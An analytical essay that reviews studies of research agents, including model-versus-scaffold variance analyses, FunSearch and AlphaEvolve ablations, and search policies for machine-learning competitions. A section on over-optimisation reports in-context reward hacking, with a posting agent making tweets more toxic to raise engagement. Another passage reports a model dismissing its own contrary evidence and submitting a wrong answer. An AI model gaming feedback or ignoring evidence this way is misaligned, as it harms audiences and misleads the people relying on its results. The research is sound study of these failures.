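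The interaction probably reflects formatting errors more than any disposition to do research. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed output in 41% of its traces, typically invalid tool arguments and, in ReAct, missing closing tags. Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately added no code to repair such output. However, a system that cannot issue a valid tool call will also not look persistent.

The 1.5% for the scaffold also applies more narrowly than the conclusion suggests. Both scaffolds are act-and-observe loops that differ mainly in the format of the model's actions, so no run tests a model without a loop or with an outer loop. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out planners, explicit summaries and teams of agents, and that its scores describe minimal scaffolds. Its claim that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the reasoning goes beyond what it tested.

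What matters most for the question of goal-directedness is that the equation predicts task success. The 41.4% is the share associated with ability, which Everitt and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness excludes. A closer test of goal-directedness could use the same data to check whether some models or scaffolds succeed less often than their ability scores predict.

A smaller part of the study touches on persistence. Two experts annotated each step of 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o by hand. GPT-4o explicitly gave up 32 times in ReAct and 22 times in tool calling, compared with 8 and 25 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o also submitted 133 final answers without sufficient justification, against 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are totals, without the number of traces behind each, so they give only a rough idea of rates. Taken at face value, they suggest that the models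 differ in how readily they stop, and that GPT-4o gives up less often in tool calling than in ReAct while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives up more often. The scaffold also changed planning in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated a plan 240 times in ReAct and 34 times in tool calling, whereas GPT-4o did so 33 and 61 times.

### Ignored evidence in the traces

Ríos-García and colleagues also turned traces into graphs. Each node is a step in an argument, such as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgment, and each arrow connects a step to one that it tests, informs or contradicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. In these graphs, they found that the agent collected evidence it never used in 68% of traces and left at least one hypothesis untested in 53%. Contrary evidence led the agent to revise a hypothesis in only 26%.

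In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The model wrote that the compound was not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it blamed the discrepancy on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

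An agent that gathers evidence and then ignores it fails to use a resource it has, so these patterns suggest low goal-directedness under the capability definition. But a trace counts as ignoring evidence if this happens even once, which is more likely in long traces with many tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best scores and tended to make the most tool calls, and it also had the highest rate of unused evidence, at 81%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Revision after refutation may be a more informative measure. Its rates were 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, a threefold difference between models in the same scaffold.

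Even these figures need caution, because they come from an appendix table and the text of the same appendix gives quite different ones, such as 4% for revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 traces, but they were checking existing labels, which is easier than producing them independently.

The researchers made the graphs only from ReAct traces, which contain explicit reasoning, so the graphs cannot show that the reasoning patterns persist across scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that agents reason the same way whatever the task requires, but the rate of unused evidence was 82% in the procedural domains and 60% in the hypothesis-driven ones. The gap could come from modest adaptation to the task or from differences in how much useless output the tools produce.

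### Starting from another run's history

Another experiment in the study changes the model's input. Ríos-García and colleagues ran each task 15 times and stored the successful and failed runs. They then started new runs from part of an old one, using either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two. The code re-executed the old tool calls to restore the environment's state. They did not tell the model that the steps came from an earlier run.

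When the task was training property predictors, giving the model one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate above the baseline. In retrosynthesis and in identifying molecules and ions, early steps did not help, and success rose only when the model received nearly the whole run. Late steps from failed runs greatly reduced success. The rate fell to 0.12 or less in identifying molecules and ions, but stayed at 0.40 or more in training property predictors.

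The paper treats the injections as an extreme form of scaffolding and takes the result as further evidence that the model limits performance. The gain from injecting a nearly complete run is hard to interpret because little work remains. The failures are more interesting, because a model disposed to check its own history could have noticed the mistake, yet these models seldom recovered. The environment may be partly responsible, since replayed steps use up a limited sample in the ion tasks.

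If a bad history does this much harm, a scaffold that clears the history after a failure might help a lot. Neither ReAct nor tool calling clears it within a task. The injections are therefore also evidence that a scaffold can matter, by controlling what the model reads.

### Why variance shares mislead

Variance shares look like a division of credit, but they behave strangely when the parts need each other. Suppose that success is 1 only if a good model runs in a good loop:

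| | Poor loop | Good loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 0 | 0 |
| **Good model** | 0 | 1 |

The average of the four cells is 1/4, and their variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

Averaged over the loops, the weak model scores 0 and the good model 1/2. Both are 1/4 from the overall average, so the model's share of the variance is (1/4)², or 1/16. By symmetry, the loop's share is also 1/16. The remaining 1/16 comes from the interaction. The variance splits into equal thirds, even though neither the model nor the loop achieves anything without the other.

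Now suppose that either part alone is enough, so that three cells contain 1 and only the weak model in the poor loop scores 0. The variance again splits into equal thirds, so one has to look at the individual cells to tell whether both parts are necessary or each can replace the other.

The shares also depend on how often each part appears in the sample. Return to the first table, and let $p$ be the proportion of runs with a good model and $q$ the proportion with a good loop, chosen independently. Then

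$$V_{\text{model}} = q^2p(1-p), \qquad V_{\text{loop}} = p^2q(1-q), \qquad V_{\text{inter}} = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

Suppose a run succeeds only when both the model and the loop are good. If half of the models and 90% of the loops are good, the model accounts for about 82% of the variance in success and the loop for 9%. If every run has a good loop, the model accounts for all of the variance. The loop is still just as necessary, but the data can't show it. The experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues is close to this last case.

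Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that among models of comparable strength, the harness, another word for the scaffold, often matters more than the model in long tasks. Limiting the comparison to such models keeps the differences between them small. In one of their examples, from the software engineering test SWE-bench Pro, six leading models differed by 4.9 percentage points in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models of very unequal strength in two similar scaffolds, so both conclusions can be correct for the systems compared.

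Researchers also choose which factor to credit with the interaction. Zhang and colleagues add it to the harness when they state their thesis, as does *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks that defines the "harness share" as the harness effect plus the interaction. Applied to the first table above, this rule credits the loop with two thirds and the model with one third. Adding the interaction to the model instead would be equally justified and would reverse the result. *MedicalHarness* also reports the interaction separately, so readers can divide it differently.

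### Reversals on scientific tasks

An interaction between model and scaffold is more convincing when a change of scaffold helps one model and hurts another. A ceiling on scores, which made the better random generator appear to gain less, cannot turn a gain into a loss, and neither can any rescaling that preserves the order of scores.

A reversal of this kind appeared on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs many models in more than one scaffold, reported the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. In CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51%, so testing only in that scaffold would have made the newer model look worse. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 rose to 78%,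 while Opus 4.1 fell by almost 10 points. The effect of switching scaffolds therefore differed by about 45 points between the two models.

The team offered two explanations without choosing between them. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Tuning of the 4.5 series cannot fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 4, from the earlier series, also gained 14 points in Claude Code. If the second explanation is right, other research scaffolds could also have procedures that make up for one model's weakness but stop a better model from working in its own way.

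The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's deficit in Claude Code amounts to about four tasks and could partly be luck. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain amounts to sixteen tasks. After the team corrected grading errors in eight tasks and removed one impossible task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached 95%. The team made the corrections after checking that combination's answers, so the 95% isn't comparable with the older scores of the other combinations.

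In materials science, *DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the scaffold made up for a weakness. The tasks use density functional theory, which computes a material's properties from quantum mechanics. The bare scaffold was a ReAct loop with four general tools: writing a file, running a command, reading output and submitting a result. The full scaffold added specialised tools, checks on the input files, domain knowledge, a helper agent for calculations that fail to settle on a value, and a verification step. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in both scaffolds with the same time and turn limits.

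The hardest task was to calculate how a crystal resists being stretched and sheared. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.18 in the bare scaffold to 0.40 in the full one, while Opus's went from 0.62 to 0.59, a difference within the noise. The average over both models rose from 0.43 to 0.51, which does not reflect how the scaffold affected either model. In the bare scaffold, DeepSeek had repeatedly written analysis code that gave results of the right size but the wrong sign. The full scaffold prescribed a fixed procedure for this step, which may have prevented the error. Opus did not make this error even in the bare scaffold.

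On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold helped the stronger of the two Opus models more, whereas here the scaffold helped only the weaker model. The CORE-Bench result resembles the example in which success requires both a good model and a good loop, and this one resembles the example in which either is enough.

Some of the gains did not depend on the model. For one class of magnetic materials, the full scaffold raised both models' scores by 0.17 on finding a crystal's relaxed structure. On a fixed set of 100 tasks, the better scaffold raised DeepSeek's average score from 0.71 to 0.88, level with Opus. Liu and colleagues compared complete packages, so they cannot tell whether the tools, the knowledge or the verification step produced the gains. This is a serious gap for the question of goal-directedness, because a verification step supplies a check that the model might otherwise have skipped,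 while a specialised tool only makes the work easier. Many of their scores are also the best of several attempts, and in one family of tasks, scores from repeated runs on the same task had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

### The same leaderboard analysed twice

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analyzed the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models and has benchmarks ranging from scientific programming to web browsing. They first predicted scores from cost and benchmark alone. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used, the opposite of what Ríos-García and colleagues found.

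That comparison is uneven because better models usually cost more, so correcting for cost removes part of the model's contribution. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy test. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for each benchmark's average difficulty, but their equation has no interaction term, and they call the study a first pass.

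Interactions between model and scaffold are common in this data but not universal, even among scientific tasks. On GAIA, a test of general assistance, two models kept their relative order in only about 58% of cases when the scaffold changed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench, a scientific benchmark, models that ranked higher in CORE-Agent tended to rank lower in Claude Code. But rankings on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, stayed largely the same when the scaffold changed. On ScienceAgentBench, also a scientific benchmark, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run.

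Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, went back to the same leaderboard with a statistical model that does include the interaction. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks models, where a reliability of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and new scaffolds of a similar kind. If a benchmark had endless tasks, its reliability would be

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

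where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance of the interaction and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. When the two variances are equal, as in the two-by-two example, a benchmark with one scaffold cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. More tasks do not help because every one of them repeats the same favourable or unfavourable match between model and scaffold.

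For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, the reliabilities on the leaderboard lay between 0.935 and 0.994. For models alone, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. The leaderboard therefore ranks complete systems quite reliably, but often ranks models much less reliably. This matters for any attempt to attribute a disposition to a model after observing it in one scaffold. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. They also come from the same leaderboard as the CORE-Bench result and the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, so the three are not independent confirmations.

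Experiments outside science give mixed results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Giving the models worked examples widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from one task to three, but this is weak evidence because each combination had only 15 tasks. *Harness-Bench* (2026) crossed ten models with seven scaffolds and found that the measured interaction between a model and a scaffold depends on which other models are in the analysis. One model scored 4.62 points higher in a scaffold called Goose than the averages predicted, but only 1.92 points higher when the researchers left a different model out.

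The strongest counterexample is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured behaviour rather than skill. It recorded whether six models behaved safely in four scaffolds on four benchmarks, in about 60,000 cases. The interaction between model and scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variance, which the study calls negligible. Because each outcome is either safe or unsafe, much of the variance is case-by-case noise, so every factor's share tends to be small. The average effect of the scaffold was about as small as the interaction. Still, in this large experiment, safe behaviour depended little on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. Persistence in research could resemble safety in this respect more than it resembles success at reproducing papers, but none of these experiments measured persistence directly.

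### The environment as a third factor

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes dividing the causes of an agent's performance into Model, Scaffold and World, where World is the environment of tools, data and feedback in which the model and scaffold operate. The motivating case is mathematics, where an agent may work with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. An agent that keeps correcting its proof until Lean accepts it looks persistent and careful, but the care comes from Lean's checks, which also constantly show the agent that its work is unfinished.

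The framework includes a template for reporting results under the headings Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. Applying it to public claims that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems showed that the reports often lacked the information needed to separate the model's contribution from the environment's support. Filling in the template discloses information but does not measure anything by itself.

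The division would be useful in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, where environment and scope had the second-largest share. Their environments differ in subject, difficulty and tools at once. In the microscope tasks, for instance, they removed an image-optimisation tool from the more open scopes. A lower score there could come from the harder problem or from the missing tool.

A third factor also adds interactions. Suppose that success requires a good model, a good scaffold and a helpful environment, and that each is present in half of the runs. The average success rate is 1/8 and the variance is 7/64, which splits into seven equal parts: one for each factor, one for the interaction of each pair, and one for the interaction of all three. In an experiment run only in the helpful environment, the variance would split into equal thirds, as in the two-by-two example. In the unhelpful environment,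 every run would fail, and neither the model nor the scaffold would seem to matter.

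## Experiments on search programs where the model only proposes candidates

The models in the crossed experiments could decide after each result whether to continue. In a search program such as AlphaEvolve, code makes that decision and the model only writes candidates, so the loop hypothesis is most likely to hold in these programs. They also make it easy to compare the loop with a one-shot baseline.

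### FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, is among the purest examples. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to several problems, including online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolves only one short function, which gives each bin a priority for the incoming item. People wrote the rest of the program.

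The code keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, which all start from the same program. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. It prints the two functions in order of score, with names ending in v0 and v1, and then adds the header of a third function, whose name ends in v2. The model writes the body. An evaluator runs the new function and discards it if it takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise the code stores the function on the same island with its score. Every four hours, the code deletes every program on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each of those islands from the best program of a surviving island.

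The code also controls how strongly the search favours good programs. It groups the programs on an island into clusters with identical scores on every test input, and picks cluster $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score, $n$ is the number of programs now on the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are constants that people set. Suppose two clusters score 10 and 8. When the temperature $T$ is 2, the code picks the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other. When $T$ is 0.5, it does so about 55 times as often. As an island fills up, $T$ falls and the search becomes greedier, until $n$ reaches a multiple of $N$ and $T$ jumps back up. In a human researcher, one might describe this as alternating between open-mindedness and concentration. Here it is one line of arithmetic, and the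 model has no access to it.

The model was Codey, which Google built on its PaLM 2 models and fine-tuned on a large amount of code. That description includes no training in planning, tool use or long tasks, and such training would have made little difference to a prompt that asks for the body of one function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one and drew about a million samples. They found that the results depended little on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code. In their view, the model makes little use of context about the problem and is best seen as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

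FunSearch still produced good results. For bin packing, it started from best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. It found rules that do this only when the item leaves almost no gap, and otherwise choose a bin that will keep more space. On simulated problems with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. FunSearch's best-known mathematical result is a set of points in eight dimensions, with no three in a line, that is larger than any found before. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

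A loop can therefore direct a model that doesn't pursue a goal across calls. As with AlphaEvolve, the loop still needs proposals aimed at the goal. Traditional genetic programming makes random changes from a list that people have to design for each problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge of human code leads to much better suggestions.

### Why keeping partial progress helps

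The random generator discussed earlier, whose loop only kept the highest of fifteen numbers, never built on its own results. FunSearch does, and a rough calculation suggests how much this can be worth. Suppose a good program needs $m$ separate changes to the starting program, and one call to the model supplies any given change with probability $p$, independently of the others. Independent calls succeed only when a single answer contains all the changes. A loop that keeps each change when it appears can collect them one at a time. The average number of calls is

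$$\text{independent calls: } \frac{1}{p^m} \qquad\qquad \text{loop: at most } \frac{m}{p}$$

If three changes are needed and each has a probability of 0.1 per attempt, independent calls take an average of 1,000 attempts, while the loop takes an average of at most 30. Both use the same model, which retains no information between calls.

The advantage depends on two conditions. First, the score has to rise with each change. Otherwise the code has no basis for keeping a program with only one of the three, and the loop needs 1,000 attempts too. This fits Romera-Paredes and colleagues' advice that FunSearch works best when the score measures degrees of improvement rather than success or failure. Second, the model must seldom get all three changes right in one answer. At a probability of 0.9 per change, independent calls need only about 1.4 attempts, so a loop can save very few. A stronger model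 can therefore make the loop look less important even if the loop works exactly as before.

Real search problems are more complicated, because changes interact and a useful step can lower the score at first. Still, some discoveries seem to need many steps. According to Novikov and colleagues, one of AlphaEvolve's methods for finding faster matrix multiplication took 15 successive mutations, which changed the optimiser, the loss function and the starting values. A single call would be unlikely to produce all of these changes from the initial program.

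### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues' comparison of AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, suggests that model quality matters more in AlphaEvolve. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, gives the model far more context, and improves as the model improves. Each guess in FunSearch took little compute, so a million of them could make up for weak proposals. Evaluating a single candidate in AlphaEvolve can take about 100 hours of computing, so testing a million is impractical.

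Novikov and colleagues also ran ablations on the search for matrix multiplication algorithms and on a problem about packing spheres. One version turned off evolution and gave the model the same initial program every time, so it is close to a one-shot baseline. Another removed the explicit background on the problem from the prompt. A third, run only on matrix multiplication, used a small model alone instead of a mixture of small and large models. They repeated the experiments three times and report that each component "is responsible for a significant improvement in the results".

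Novikov and colleagues published the outcomes only as curves of performance against computing budget, so the effect sizes can't be compared exactly. No version combined the small model with evolution switched off, so the experiment can't show whether evolution helps a weak model more than a strong one. The third version changed the variety of proposals as well as the strength of the model, since Novikov and colleagues use the mixture of models partly to get more varied proposals. The ablations do support the conclusion that neither the loop nor the model was enough for the full result, because performance fell both when the same models ran without evolution and when a weaker model ran in the same loop.

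### Repeated sampling as a competitor

Switching off one part of a system can make that part look more necessary than it is, because the rest of the system has been tuned to work with it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, instead built two simple methods from scratch. The first, independent sampling, is a one-shot baseline that generates each program without reference to the others. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in rounds. After each round, it randomly picks some of the programs that ran without error and includes them in the next prompt. The score is used only at the end, to choose the best program.

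They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential method did so on six. All three methods reached the same value on two problems, so independent sampling won outright on two and the sequential method won outright on four. In three other domains, including machine-learning competitions, at least one simple method also did as well as a purpose-built system.

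Comparing the two simple methods isolates the effect of showing the model earlier programs. In the published results, the sequential method did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and equally well on three. The advantage of feeding programs back was modest, and it came without selecting programs by score between rounds.

The result is limited because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, due to cost. It also split its calls among three Gemini 2.5 models, two of them cheaper and weaker, while the simple methods used only the strongest, so the proposals weren't equally good. And $20 may be too little for a search whose advantage appears after many rounds. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, a naive baseline caught up with the full evolutionary system on one circle-packing problem but needed more than twice as many evaluations. On a larger version of the problem,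 only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

Gideoni and colleagues found that what people put into the search mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve matched the best published circle packing in all three runs when its prompt was full of expert hints, and in one of three with a plain prompt. When they rewrote another problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods improved by more than any search had under the old formulation. They concluded that much of the machinery in these pipelines may be redundant. This shifts some of the credit for goal-directedness from the selection code to the people who define the objective and the space of candidates, but not to the model.

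*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. It compares automated research with fuzz testing, which looks for software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Most runs find no bug, but a modern fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reached and concentrates on inputs that reached new parts. The paper counts a procedure as search only if feedback affects what the system tries next. A procedure that uses feedback only to rank finished attempts is still close to repeated sampling, even if it arranges them in a tree. FunSearch is a search by this standard, since the scores determine what the next prompt contains.

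Fuzzing shows that directed proposals can beat blind ones even when no part of the system has anything like a disposition. In one test that He and colleagues cite, a fuzzer that used numerical gradients to alter its inputs got past 97.0% of a program's branch conditions, compared with 77.4% for random alteration. They predict a similar gain for research agents, with feedback-directed search yielding more confirmed discoveries per unit of cost than repeated sampling when the model, task, budget and final check are the same. They present this as a prediction to test and acknowledge that repeated sampling can work well.

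The paper's own evidence is one example, which it calls an existence proof. An agent had to discover the law governing a simulated world with three hidden kinds of particle. In one run, it worked as usual. In the other, a panel showed it after each experiment how well its current law fitted the data and which conditions it had already explored, and it had to acknowledge both before acting. The first run's explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75, and the second's scored 1.0. In the second run, the agent responded to the poor fit by testing whether the particles differed in charge, which was the missing idea. With only two runs, the difference could be luck. The agent also chose its own experiments, so the gain depended on a model that could interpret the readings and act on them. The paper's claim that feedback, not the capacity to generate ideas, is the central bottleneck in automated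 research goes well beyond this evidence.

### Search policy and operators

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) make the most careful attempt to study a search program's parts separately. They distinguish the *search policy*, which selects the earlier solution to work on next, from the *operators*, which turn it into a new one. Most operators are prompts for one task: drafting, improving or debugging a solution, or combining two. The researchers tested agents on 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from the competition site Kaggle. Each run had 24 hours and one graphics processor, and they measured how often runs would have won a medal.

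The starting point was AIDE, an existing system with a greedy policy: it always improves the solution with the best validation score, which is a score on data set aside from training. Toledo and colleagues compared this with an evolutionary policy and with Monte Carlo tree search, which moves down a tree of solutions by choosing at each level the one with the highest value of

$$h(v \mid u) = Q(v) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v) + \varepsilon}}$$

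$Q(v)$ is the average score found so far at solution $v$ and below it, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to $v$, $u$ is the parent of $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term is large for solutions that the search has rarely visited. The constant $c$ sets how much weight this term gets, and when $c$ is zero, the search gives no bonus for exploration.

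With AIDE's operators, tree search gave nearly the same medal rate at three settings of $c$, from 0 to 0.75, and the evolutionary policy did not improve it. Removing AIDE's memory, a running summary of all earlier designs and their scores, also left the medal rate almost unchanged. The code chose different starting points, but the model's proposals apparently did not differ enough for that choice to matter.

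Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. They prompted the model to reason at length and to propose simple solutions first and more complex ones after several attempts. When the model drafts or improves a solution, the only earlier attempts in its prompt are those made from the same starting point, to discourage repetition. When it debugs, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier fixes, so that it doesn't undo and redo the same change. With DeepSeek R1 as the model and the greedy policy unchanged, the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing the greedy policy with tree search then raised it to 47%.

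A better policy therefore helped only once the operators were better, and it then added 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 from the operators. The 1.5 points may be chance, because results on this benchmark vary a lot between runs. All the agents with the new operators performed about equally well after ten hours, and clear differences between them appeared only after nineteen. For gold medals alone, the greedy policy was slightly ahead with DeepSeek R1, and tree search was slightly ahead with OpenAI's o3. The clearer finding is that the policy mattered little, though Toledo and colleagues emphasise the interplay between policy and operators.

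The operators are prompts and memory rules, which belong to the scaffold as much as the policy does, so this result doesn't favour the model over the loop. The same model wrote the code before and after the change. The experiment separates two parts of the scaffold and finds that the code that prompts the model matters more than the code that selects candidates. The environment had an even larger effect. AIDE with o1-preview had a medal rate of 45.9% in the paper's own, more reliable computing setup, compared with the 35.2% that other researchers had reported.

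*FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. A simple greedy agent almost equalled the best tree-search agent, and both were well ahead of the rest. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where improvements were plentiful, and tree or evolutionary search where they were rare. Another agent, which starts greedily and explores more widely when progress stalls, beat all six. Its code reacts to failure by trying something different, a behaviour that people readily attribute to a determined researcher. The 2026 study found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance, but an earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), which had only eight tasks, found that more diverse exploration went with better results.

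*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) shows most clearly how these programs depend on the model's proposals. It ran an evolutionary loop with and without a step that searches the scientific literature before the model writes a proposal. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the initial program scored 0.791. Without the literature search, the best program scored 0.797 and appeared in the first generation. The loop kept running just as it did with the search, but the model proposed nothing better. With the search, the score reached 0.815 in the fifth generation. On a circle-packing task, the scores were 2.735 without the search and 2.981 with it.

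### Over-optimisation across cycles

A feedback loop can also push a system too far towards what the scorer rewards. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form of this. In in-context reward hacking, a model uses feedback from earlier cycles, with no change to its weights, to do better on an objective and causes harm as a side effect. The paper's leading example is an agent that writes Twitter posts to attract engagement. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases engagement but also makes the text more toxic. A test that asks the model for one post would miss this, because the drift appears only when outputs come back as inputs.

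In that example the model responds to what it reads. A loop can also over-optimise with no such response, through selection alone. Suppose $n$ candidates are equally good, and each one's measured score is its true quality plus an error spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$. If the code keeps the candidate with the highest measured score, the earlier result for the random generator, rescaled to this range, gives the winner an average error of

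$$a\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

When scoring errors are up to 5 points in either direction, a single candidate's score is right on average. But the highest score among forty candidates is about 4.8 points too high, even though no candidate was written to exploit the scorer.

The later evidence from search programs looks more like this second mechanism. Gideoni and colleagues examined searches for agent scaffolds that answer competition mathematics questions. The searches scored each scaffold on only three passes through the questions. When the researchers rescored the winning scaffolds with ten passes, accuracy on the same questions fell, and on new questions the scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers. ShinkaEvolve had no advantage over independent sampling here, because both had largely selected scaffolds that scored well by luck.

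Toledo and colleagues found that during AIDE's 24-hour runs, the medal rate implied by its own validation scores kept rising, while the rate on the hidden test data levelled off and even fell slightly. They then tested whether relying on validation scores hurt results during the search or in the choice of the final solution. Letting the tree search use the hidden test scores throughout, which no real system could do, raised its medal rate by 9.4 points, and the same change raised AIDE's by 16.6. Using the test scores only to choose the final solution closed the whole gap for tree search and evolution, and more than 60% of it for the greedy policies. The rest of the greedy policies' gap presumably came from building on solutions that only looked good. Some of the gain is luck, because picking the highest test score also favours candidates that happened to do well on the test data.

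In the tree search and the evolutionary search, the model had therefore often written a better program than the one the loop finally selected for submission. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores, and counting only the best of them, recovered about 10 points without changing the model or the search.

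## Experiments that add or remove research procedure

Search programs like AlphaEvolve don't follow a scientific method, but other developers tell the model to state a hypothesis, predict the result, run the test and write down what it learned. A system that follows these steps looks more purposeful than one that only keeps the higher-scoring result. Experimenters can test whether the steps actually help it reach its goal by adding or removing them while keeping the model the same.

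### An imposed scientific cycle

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind. Its agent, which ran on the model GLM-4.7, had to write a program that finds DNA motifs. These are the short, slightly variable patterns where proteins called transcription factors bind to switch genes on and off. The program has to work out a factor's motif from stretches of DNA that the factor bound in a laboratory experiment. The main score is the probability that the motif it finds matches a random bound sequence better than a random control sequence, so guessing scores 0.5.

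The full procedure takes the agent through one cycle per session:

1. The model reads the log of earlier attempts, the results for each transcription factor and its own notes on what causes what.
2. It writes a hypothesis and predicts the next score as a numerical range.
3. It changes the program and tries it on four or five factors, with the chance to fix it if it fails.
4. A validator outside the agent's control scores the program on 15 factors and keeps it if it is an improvement.
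5. In the next session, the model compares its prediction with the result, a step that Smith calls reconciliation.

When Smith only told the model to follow the scientific method, it skipped the prediction or wrote the hypothesis afterwards, so the final design makes it produce a file at each step. If several attempts in a row bring no improvement, a second agent takes over, named after Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions. This agent does not receive the log of past experiments, and its prompt contains an assumption to question and an idea from an unrelated field, such as load-bearing analysis in architecture.

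The system wrote a program that scored 0.842 on 132 transcription factors and ran 11 times as fast as STREME, a standard tool that scored 0.803. The main search had produced 17 improvements in about 64 attempts. Smith at first took this as a sign of hypothesis-driven reasoning, then removed parts of the procedure to check.

### The arms and the one-shot nulls

Smith registered the comparison before the first run, including the success measure and stopping rules. Each *arm*, or version of the system, got ten runs of fifteen scored attempts, with the same model, starting program and validator. Four arms each removed one element of the procedure, and another removed all of it. Later amendments added four more arms, including one whose prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, the starting program and the last attempt.

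The main comparison was with one-shot nulls. Smith collected 114 independent sessions with the full procedure's prompt and 88 with the prompt of the arm that has no procedure. The best of fifteen such sessions uses as many scored attempts as one run of the loop. If a pool contains $N$ scores, sorted from the lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to the highest, $x_{(N)}$, the expected best of $n$ random draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

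With $n = 15$ and $N = 114$, the ten best sessions carry about three quarters of the weight, so a null result like this needs a large pool. Smith estimated the value by simulation at about 0.846 for both pools. Single sessions averaged 0.764 in the first pool and 0.780 in the second.

| Version of the loop | Mean score after 15 attempts | Against the full-prompt null | Against the no-procedure null |
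|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | above | above |
| No reconciliation | 0.854 | marginally above | above |
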